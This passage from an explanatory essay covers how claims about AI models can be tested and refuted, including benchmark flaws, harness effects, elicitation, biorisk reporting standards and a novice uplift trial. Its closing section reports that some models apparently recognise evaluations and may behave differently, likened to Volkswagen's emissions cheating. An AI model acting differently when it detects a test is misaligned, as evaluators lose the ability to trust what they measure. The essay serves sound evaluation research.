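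Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend a practice from software engineering, in which testers list specific situations that a program must handle and check each one. They also recommend ranking these situations by how much harm a failure would do, and testing the model together with the other systems it will work with. For a sepsis model, one situation might be a patient whose weakened immune system prevents a fever. The claim "the model detects sepsis in patients without a fever" could be badly wrong even if the overall AUC stayed at 0.90.

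The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how many extra failures such tests would find. Someone also has to think of the situations to test. And a list of hard cases can't replace a representative sample, because it doesn't show how often the model will fail or how many false alarms nurses will have to handle.

### What would happen if doctors acted differently

Accurate sepsis alerts don't necessarily save lives, and Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure whether these alerts did. The claim that they reduce deaths means that fewer patients die when doctors receive the alerts than would have died without them.

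Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, study simulators designed to make this kind of prediction. These simulators, called digital twins, predict how a real process, such as a patient's illness, will respond to different actions. By their definition, a twin is correct if, for every starting state and sequence of actions, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones would. It doesn't have to predict each patient's outcome exactly.

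Suppose 70 of the 100 patients in the records received extra fluids, and 56 of those 70 recovered. A twin predicts that 80% of the 100 patients would recover if they all received fluids. The prediction matches the recovery rate among the treated patients, but this doesn't show that it is right. The doctors may have given fluids to patients who looked stronger, without recording how they looked. Statisticians call this problem unmeasured confounding, which means that an unrecorded factor influences both treatment and outcome.

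Nobody knows how the 30 untreated patients would have done with fluids, and even a million records of the same kind would leave that outcome unknown for about 30% of the patients. To certify the twin from such records, the tester would have to assume there was no unmeasured confounding, which is rarely safe in medicine. A trial that randomly assigned fluids would make that assumption unnecessary.

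The records can still refute some predictions. The recovery rate for all 100 patients would be 56% if none of the 30 untreated patients would have recovered with fluids, and 86% if all of them would have. A prediction of 95% is therefore wrong, whatever the doctors' reasons were. The records cannot rule out either 60% or 80%, although at least one of those predictions must be wrong.

Charles Manski, an econometrician, published the general version of this argument in 1990. If a share *p* of patients received the treatment and their average outcome was *m*, then the average outcome if everyone received it lies between

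*pm* + (1 − *p*)*L* and *pm* + (1 − *p*)*U*,

where *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest possible outcomes. In the example *p* is 0.7, *m* is 0.8, *L* is 0 and *U* is 1. The bounds are (1 − *p*)(*U* − *L*) apart, so they are of little use for rare treatments. If only 5 of the 100 patients had received fluids, the bounds would be 95 percentage points apart. With a sample of patients, the tester must also allow for chance.

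Treatments that last several hours make the problem worse, because few patients receive exactly the same sequence of doses. Cornish and colleagues reduce the difficulty by using what happened along the way. Suppose a twin makes a prediction about patients whose blood pressure is still low after one hour of fluids. It predicts how many of them would recover with a second hour. The records of another 100 patients show the following:

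- 20 received no fluids in the first hour.
- 40 received fluids and their blood pressure rose.
- 40 received fluids and their blood pressure stayed low. Of these, 36 received a second hour of fluids, and 27 of the 36 recovered.

The tester can drop the patients whose blood pressure rose, because the prediction isn't about them. The 20 who received no fluids must stay in the calculation, because nobody knows how their blood pressure would have responded. That leaves 60 patients, 24 of whom did not receive the full treatment. If none of the 24 would have recovered with it, the recovery rate is 27 out of 60, or 45%. If all 24 would have, the rate is 51 out of 60, or 85%. The twin is wrong if its prediction falls outside this range.

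Cornish and colleagues tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Pulse is based on physiological equations rather than trained on examples, but their method uses only the simulator's inputs and outputs, so it would also work for a learned simulator. They used 5% of the patients to choose which hypotheses to test and the other 95% to test them.

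Each hypothesis concerned a group of patients, a sequence of doses over up to four hours, and one of 14 measurements, such as heart rate. The hypothesis was that Pulse's average was either no higher than the upper bound or no lower than the lower bound. To keep the bounds close together, the researchers cut off the highest and lowest fifths of each measurement's range and replaced values beyond each cut-off with the cut-off itself, in both the real and the simulated data. They tested 1,442 hypotheses and corrected for the number of tests, which kept the chance of any false refutation to at most 5%.

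The table shows the four measurements with the most refutations, alongside the results from Manski's original bounds:

| Measurement | Refuted with the new bounds | Refuted with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |

Pulse's averages were too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose. For each measurement, the errors all went in the same direction, which gives the developers a clue about what to fix.

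Comparing the simulator, Pulse, directly with the observed patients would have been misleading. In one example, its predictions for bicarbonate in the blood were close to the observed values, but the bounds refuted them after the first hour. In another, the predictions were further from the observed values, yet the bounds didn't refute them. Those predictions may have been right, because the patients who received those doses may not have been typical.

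Only 2 of the 154 hypotheses about systolic blood pressure failed. This is weak evidence that Pulse simulates blood pressure correctly, because wide bounds let many wrong predictions pass. The refutations also apply only to patients like those in the records, who came from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The simulator could still be right for patients elsewhere if they respond differently to the same treatment.

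## When a model fails a test, what has been refuted?

Suppose the mole classifier makes 18 errors on the hospital's 100 moles. Under the agreed rule, 16 or more errors refute the company's claim of at least 90% accuracy. The company replies that the laboratory must have got some of the diagnoses wrong. It could be right, and recounting the errors won't show whether it is.

The claim by itself doesn't predict how many errors the hospital will count. The prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, which are all the other things that must hold for the result to bear on the claim. If *H* is the claim, *A* the auxiliary assumptions and *O* the predicted result, the logic of a failed test is

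*H* and *A* together imply *O*; *O* is false; so *H* and *A* are not both true.

When a model fails a test, logic alone can't determine whether to give up the hypothesis or one of the assumptions behind the test. This is the Duhem–Quine thesis, which the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued for in physics and the American logician Willard Van Orman Quine extended to all knowledge. For example, when Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, some of his critics replied that the telescope might have produced what he saw.

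A small fault in an auxiliary assumption can determine whether a model passes a test. If the laboratory mislabels 5% of moles at random, a classifier that is right 90% of the time will agree with the laboratory only 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). Its chance of making 16 or more apparent errors then rises from 4% to about a third.

Tests of models usually depend on at least these assumptions:

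| Assumption about | How a good model can fail if it is false |
|---|---|
| Labels | The answer key is wrong |
| Sampling | The test cases are harder than the cases the claim covers |
| Prompt | The instructions omit a requirement or ask for something impossible |
| Output limits | The model runs out of space before it finishes its answer |
| Scoring code | The program that marks the answers rejects a correct one |
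| Test harness | The software that connects the model to the test discards information the model needs |

### A rebuilt test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether models' accuracy on the standard ImageNet test images would hold on new images. They collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had crowd workers check the labels as the original team had done. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and most of the others lost between 11 and 14 percentage points.

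Chance can't explain the drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Years of tuning on the same test images could also have caused it, but then the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.1 extra points on the new ones. That left how the images were sampled as the main remaining explanation.

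Recht and colleagues therefore built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs. They chose images by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed the named object. The original test images averaged 71%.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
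| At least 70% of workers agreed | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most workers agreed | 93% | +2.1 points |

They had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, so the choice among correctly labelled images was enough to change accuracy by 14 points. But this didn't explain the first row, where the models did much worse than on the original images even though the new ones seemed slightly easier.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the problem to the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so luck could raise its score. Most of the candidates were poor examples of their class, so one with a high score had probably been lucky. The original images had already survived one screening, so their high scores owed less to luck. New images therefore tended to be worse examples of their class than the originals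 they matched.

If this explanation was right, a fresh group of workers should select the new images less often than the originals. Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, who selected the new images 80.7% of the time and the originals 85.2%. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The correction also weakened the evidence against excessive tuning as an explanation for the drop. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images now went with 1.01 extra points on the new ones, give or take 0.09, so the newest models no longer had a clear advantage. Excessive tuning is therefore one possible cause of the remaining drop, along with other differences between the two sets of images. The original result refutes the claim that the models' accuracy does not depend on how the photographs are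 chosen, but it does not show that the models were 12 points worse than advertised.

### Impossible puzzles and long answers

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

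In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which are language models that write out long workings before they answer. The models handled small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight disks. In River Crossing, where pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat without leaving an actor with a rival's agent, most models failed with three or more pairs. The researchers concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity.

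In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests for the models' failures. One objection was plainly correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the Apple team had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. The team left these puzzles out of the revised version of its paper.

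In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. The unsolvable versions don't affect the Apple team's results for three pairs, because that puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

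Lawsen also objected that the models ran out of space for their answers. Language models produce text in short pieces called tokens, and the main models in the Apple study could produce at most 64,000 of them. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes 40,950 tokens, which fits within that limit, and one for 13 disks takes 81,910, which does not. But the models had failed at around eight disks.

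An earlier version of Lawsen's reply assumed that a model repeats its whole list after every move, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen kept the conclusion but changed the explanation to say that models choose to stop early. At least one model did write that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long.

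If a model only stops early, its list of moves should be correct but incomplete. Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Two later experiments removed the need for long answers. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had two models make one move at a time in a program that tracked the disks and blocked illegal moves. The models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution, often because they got stuck in loops, though the researchers ran each test only once.

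Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded. This supports a different claim, that a model may know the method and still be unable to carry out 32,767 moves without a mistake.

A collapse in accuracy also doesn't show that the models had reached a limit in their reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% of the time with eight and almost never with ten. This simple account doesn't fit all the data, because it predicts that the first mistake will come equally early regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake at around move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve.

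Still, if occasional slips are the main problem, correcting them should help a great deal. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made a separate request to a language model for every move and repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

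1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* at 99% and *k* at 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. That refutes the claim that no system built from language models can carry out such a long procedure, but it doesn't support the claim that one of these models can do so in a single answer, because the researchers had divided the task into steps and added the voting.

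### Wrong answer keys

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden software tests then check whether the change is correct. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws.

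In one problem, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one fault but the tests cover three.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set. If no model could pass them without inside information, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. A model's remaining failures were therefore poor evidence of any weakness in programming.

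GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on later release notes for the software. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the official solutions or details of the problem descriptions, presumably because they had seen them in training. A model that remembered the answer could therefore pass hidden tests that a good programmer might fail.

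OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the tests were too lax and let incomplete solutions pass. The best score had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the set.

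OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests that its models fail, but people who checked physics benchmarks found similar problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded leading models' answers on six benchmarks. Errors in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the supposed mistakes they audited. On two benchmarks, the main problem was the grading. The experts also found many cases where the model's solution was correct and the official one was wrong.

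### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out while playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to the official test harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that this harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. An alternative, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its previous work.

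ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter run cost $19,000 and the standard run cost $26,000, so the higher score didn't come from spending more. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed a later model, GPT-6.2, at 100%.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores can differ this much even if neither harness is faulty. The claim that this model scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 is true with the adapter and false with the standard harness, so the harness belongs in the claim, as the camera does in the claim about moles. A company whose own software preserves the model's reasoning should probably go by the higher score. Someone comparing models from different developers may prefer the standard harness because it is the same for every model, although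 the same restriction can hurt some models more than others.

### When is it fair to blame the test?

In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, attributed the deviation to an unknown planet, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 an observer found Neptune close to that position. Mercury was also straying from its predicted path, and astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

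Popper allowed scientists to save a theory with a new auxiliary assumption only if the assumption made the whole system easier to refute. An assumption that merely explains away the failure is ad hoc. Lakatos developed this into a requirement that the revised theory make new predictions and that some of them come true. The proposals that Neptune and Vulcan existed both made new predictions, but only Neptune's were confirmed.

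By this standard, Engstrom and colleagues' explanation of the ImageNet result resembles the hypothesis of Neptune, because the new workers' choices could have contradicted it. Lawsen's explanation of the Hanoi failures resembles the hypothesis of Vulcan, because it implied that models would do much better if they could give short answers, and they did not do much better. The objection about River Crossing needed no such prediction, since anyone can check mathematically that the puzzles have no solution.

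Many auxiliary assumptions can be checked directly before the test. A simple search program can check whether a small puzzle is solvable. For a programming benchmark, several engineers can solve the problem from the description alone, to see whether their solutions pass the tests. Confirming that the official solution passes isn't enough, because the tests were often written to fit it. The hospital can send the laboratory some samples whose diagnosis other experts have already confirmed.

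The company and the hospital should also agree in advance which excuses will count, and put them in the registered test plan. They might agree that a second laboratory will re-examine disputed moles without seeing the classifier's labels, and that the hospital will exclude photographs from any camera that fails a calibration check. If the company thinks of another excuse after the result, it can ask for a new test, but the failure stands until then.

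An audit of a model's failures needs to cover its passes as well. Suppose a model truly solves 60 of 100 programming tasks, but the tests reject 10 of its correct solutions and accept 10 incorrect ones. Its score is still 60%, which matches its true rate. If the developer audits only the failures, the score rises to 70%. OpenAI chose the 138 problems in its first audit because a model had often failed them, so that audit could not show how many incorrect solutions were passing elsewhere in the set.

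Critics of AI can make the opposite mistake. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that human-level general intelligence is impossible for a machine, and they attribute high benchmark scores partly to flawed tests and to models having seen the answers. Seeing the answers can raise a score, but most of the flaws that OpenAI's first audit found can't explain high scores, because they made tests reject correct solutions.

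As further evidence, Landgrebe and Smith note that leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro when it came out, although they concede that its tasks are also harder. By the time of OpenAI's second audit, the best score was 80.3%. Subtracting the 34.1% of tasks that human reviewers considered broken still leaves at least 46%. Models may have seen some of these public tasks in training, but OpenAI found fewer signs of it than in the older set. To test whether such exposure explains high scores, someone would have to write new problems, keep them private, and say beforehand how far the scores should fall.

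## Why are claims about general-purpose models especially hard to refute?

The mole company can write a refutable claim because its classifier has one job, whereas a large language model may draft contracts, repair software and answer medical questions. Its developer may advertise it as good at "reasoning". If it then fails a logic puzzle, the developer can reply that reasoning is more than puzzles, that the tester wrote a poor prompt, or that a newer version gets it right. A pass can also mislead, because the puzzle may have been in the training data or the model may have detected that it was being tested.

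### What does a score for "reasoning" measure?

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that it is fairly clear how to score a program that detects a rare disease, because everyone agrees on what it should do. But a single question on MMLU-Pro, a test meant to probe general understanding and reasoning, may require factual recall, skill with language and several kinds of reasoning at once. Jo and Wilson conclude that a score on such a test does not measure a capability directly. People infer the capability from the score, and the inference depends on a theory of how the capability produces right answers. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state that theory.

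Educational testing offers several. The simplest treats the average score as the capability. Item response theory also takes account of how hard each question is. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. A model that gets 73% of questions right has an ability of 1 if their difficulty is 0, but an ability of 3 if their difficulty is 2. Other theories divide ability into skills. Working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer counts against at least one of them.

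Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven openly available language models on eight tasks, with each question worded in several ways. Average scores and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. The two theories based on skills gave different results for social reasoning. One could explain poor film recommendations only by a lack of social reasoning. The other also included world knowledge and attributed many of the errors to it, so the same answers produced markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

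A developer could therefore keep defending the claim "our model is good at social reasoning" by changing theories after seeing the answers. Jo and Wilson's remedy is an Evaluation Card, on which evaluators state what a higher score means, which skills the tasks require, which conditions they held fixed, and whether other plausible theories lead to the same conclusion. Evaluators don't have to state what result would refute the claim. To prevent developers from changing theories afterward, the card would need to include that result and be filled in before the test is run.

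### Deriving the test from the claim

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, proposes a procedure for working from a claimed capability to a test:

1. State the capability that the developer claims.
2. Identify the theory that says what this capability consists of.
3. Work out what the theory requires of the system and its surroundings.
4. Check whether the proposed test can tell a system with the capability from one that gets the same score in another way.

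The paper's worked example is a proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously. They suggest comparing how many attempts a machine and a person need to learn a new task. Kalaitzidis objects that they also appeal to cybernetics, a theory in which learning means correcting errors through continual feedback from the environment. A machine might instead learn a task in few attempts because it was trained on many similar ones. To check whether the machine is learning from feedback, a tester could interrupt the feedback and see whether learning gets worse.

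The fourth step resembles Mayo's demand for severity, because passing a test is poor evidence for a capability if systems that lack it would probably pass too. But the procedure suits only claims about how a system works inside. A hospital that wants accurate summaries of patients' records may not care how a system produces them, as long as they stay accurate when the records change.

Kalaitzidis says the procedure would be refuted if standard benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests derived this way. The paper doesn't include that comparison. Kalaitzidis also predicts that independent researchers who follow the steps will reach similar requirements, but counts any disagreement between them as "a finding rather than a defect", which makes this prediction hard to refute.

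Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, asked whether benchmarks measure what their designers say they measure, another question of construct validity. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject, and had a language model rate 16,108 questions on each. Many benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to measure, or also required other abilities. Designers can also make a test harder without demanding more of the ability it is meant to measure. For example, if a model must get ten simple additions right to earn one mark, it has more chances to make a mistake, but each addition is as easy as before.

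The same scales yield predictions that can fail. If a model's profile puts it at level 2 for logical reasoning and a new question requires level 4, the profile implies that the model will probably get the question wrong. A run of right answers to such questions would count against the profile. An average score gives no such prediction about individual questions. In tests on 15 language models, predictions based on the scales were better than those of rival methods, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. The predictions depend on the ratings, which are an auxiliary assumption, although the researchers checked a language model's ratings against people's.

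### Progress without hypotheses

Broad benchmarks have nevertheless served developers well. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that researchers in this field start from a result they can reproduce, try changes, and keep whatever raises the score. They seldom begin with a prediction to confirm or refute. This approach has produced rapid progress with little theory. Jo and Wilson discuss a similar view, that a benchmark is an engineer's rule of thumb whose score needs only to rise when the product gets better.

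That is a good defence of using benchmarks to choose between two versions of a model, but it doesn't support the claims a developer then makes to customers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how comparisons between models have moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where developers highlight selected benchmarks. Nguyen notes that small changes in the choice of tasks can change the models' ranking, so a developer that picks its benchmarks after seeing the scores has a good chance of finding some on which its model leads.

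Some predictions about general-purpose models can be refuted. Nguyen's example is scaling laws, formulas that predict how a network's average prediction error will fall as developers add data, computing power or weights. Researchers can calculate a larger network's error before training it, then check whether they were right. But they cannot tell from a lower error in predicting text which tasks the network will be able to do.

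A buyer can avoid much of the difficulty by testing a claim about a specific task instead of one about "reasoning". A hospital that wants a language model to summarise discharge letters can choose its own patients, metric and threshold, as it did for moles. The result will be little evidence of how well the model handles contracts or software, but the hospital doesn't need to know that.

### "The model cannot do this"

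Some of the most important claims about general-purpose models are that they lack an ability, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. One confirmed success would refute such a claim, but the claim is hard to support because it covers every prompt, every tool and any number of attempts, and a tester tries only a few. A failed attempt is poor evidence that the ability is missing if the prompt was so clumsy that a capable model would have failed too.

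Testers call getting a model to perform at its best "elicitation". A bad prompt can hide an improvement, and so can the format of a test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one answer from a list. When the test's makers required them to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling.

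The number of attempts also matters. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Capability Frontier* that benchmarks understate what language models can do because they usually report one model on one run. If a model solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts, five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one solution. The user also needs to recognise the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a program that either runs or crashes and much harder when it is advice about a laboratory procedure.

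### What would have changed the developer's mind?

Developers usually publish their safety tests in a model report, also called a system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard with 28 criteria for the parts of these reports that cover benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Under one criterion, developers should describe their elicitation, including the prompts, the tools and the limits on computing time. Under another, they should state what evidence would have "falsified" their conclusion and whether they had registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

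Their model answer imagines a developer that had sent its conditions to two government institutes before testing. It would have moved its model to a higher risk level if at least three of these five things had happened:

- The model beat the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Access to the model raised novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers got past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
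- Internal tests found a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel judged that the model needed stronger protections.

This is a usable refutation condition, and it prevents the developer from deciding afterwards which bad results matter. But STREAM assesses how well a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are. A developer could meet the criterion with thresholds so high that no current model would reach them, or with tests that prompt a dangerous model so poorly that it fails.

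Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None stated concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but did not explain how it would combine the results to judge the risk higher or lower. None of the reports fully described its elicitation either.

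All three reports were published before STREAM, so the developers had not ignored it. Reed and colleagues, who also helped write STREAM, chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of their time. They let the companies comment on the scores. Three reports from one spring can't show what developers do now.

A developer can also stop claiming that the ability is absent. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that Anthropic added protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out the higher level of risk. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes the same change at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which came to accept that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities and to rely on safeguards against misuse. This reverses the burden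 of proof, much as a cautious hospital does when it assumes that a classifier is inadequate. Weak elicitation no longer helps the developer, which now has to show that its safeguards hold, and that again means searching hard for a way past them.

### A trial with 153 novices

A more direct approach measures what people achieve with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to language models and the internet, and the rest access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together represent how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety classifiers.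 The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used the models.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the core tasks, as assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Finished the core tasks, actual | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
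| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The trial found no significant difference in the main outcome, but this does not show that the models didn't help. So few people finished that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in the success rate to more than a doubling.

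The result does count against some claims. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that the models would raise the completion rate by about 22 percentage points, slightly more than doubling it. The data are incompatible with a 22-point rise, since a rough 95% interval for the difference ends at about 6 points, but they are compatible with a doubling, because twice a very small rate is still small. STREAM's example condition, a rise of at least 30 points, would clearly not have been met for these tasks, while a condition stated as a ratio would have remained unresolved. Developers therefore need to decide in advance whether they care about the rise in percentage points or the ratio, because doubling a small risk of catastrophic harm may matter a great deal.

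Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with language models, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The difference in growing cells was significant only among people who attended nearly every session. This was one of several comparisons, so the result may be partly luck.

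The trial also tested particular users. About 40% of those with language models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better training might have produced better results. The trial is therefore evidence about what novices did with mid-2025 models after a four-hour introduction, not about the most that a determined group could achieve. Even so, it tested how much a model helps someone in a laboratory, which is what people worry about and which readers can only guess from a benchmark score.

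### Models that change before the study appears

Partway through the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5, and the participants with language models gained access to it. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, developers had released newer models. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) attributes such delays to the time needed for study, writing and peer review.

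*Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic papers that fixed much of its wording in advance, measured the problem. It searched 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran their tests, on an index that combines many benchmarks and scores GPT-5 at 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

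The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, and for the rest the audit usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. This gap may be smaller because researchers who reported dates also chose models more carefully, or because the assumed dates were too late and made the other papers' models look older than they were when tested.

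An old result can still be true of the model that produced it, but it becomes misleading when the authors extend it to every model. The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. Suppose researchers test GPT-4o mini without tools and conclude that "language models fail at clinical diagnosis". Success by any language model would refute this claim, but a test of one small model had little chance of doing so. Testing a better model that was already on sale might have refuted it before the paper came out.

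By the criteria the audit had set, its thesis would have been refuted if fewer than 5% of abstracts made such general claims, or if at least half of the papers on reasoning models reported whether they had switched reasoning on. The share of abstracts making general claims was ten times the 5% threshold, though that threshold was lenient, since the thesis would have survived a figure of 6%. Only 21.2% of the full papers reported whether reasoning was switched on. A language model classified most of the abstracts, but in a sample of 231 that two people also coded, the share making general claims was almost the same, at 53.2%.

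The audit did not rerun any of the studies, so it can't show how many conclusions would change with a newer model. It proposes a 13-item checklist for authors to report details such as the exact model version, the date and the settings. Reporting these details narrows the claim to the model tested under those conditions, so later models can't make it false. A reader who wants to know about today's model still needs a new test, which takes much less work if the researchers have published a procedure that others can rerun on each release.

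Under STREAM, developers are instead asked to predict how much better a model will perform over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. Because the prediction covers a set period, later results can refute it. Testing by outsiders is also still needed, even though publication is slow. Julia Powles, a law professor quoted by Axios, argues for peer-reviewed studies because without them the only checks on these systems are inside the companies that build them.

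### Models that have seen the test, or recognise it

Nguyen says a benchmark score is evidence of a broader ability only if the model hasn't trained on the test questions and has learned what they are about. Both conditions are hard to check. Developers train on so much text that they often can't tell whether it included the questions, and a model may get the right answers from a clue that works only on the test. Image classifiers, for example, recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. New questions and changed backgrounds can expose these failures.

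A harder problem arises when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. Software in the cars detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions while it ran, so repeating the test would never have revealed what the cars emitted on the road. The same problem can arise with a language model even if nobody programs it to behave this way. System cards from 2026 report signs that some models recognise when they are being evaluated, such as remarks in their written reasoning that a situation looks artificial.

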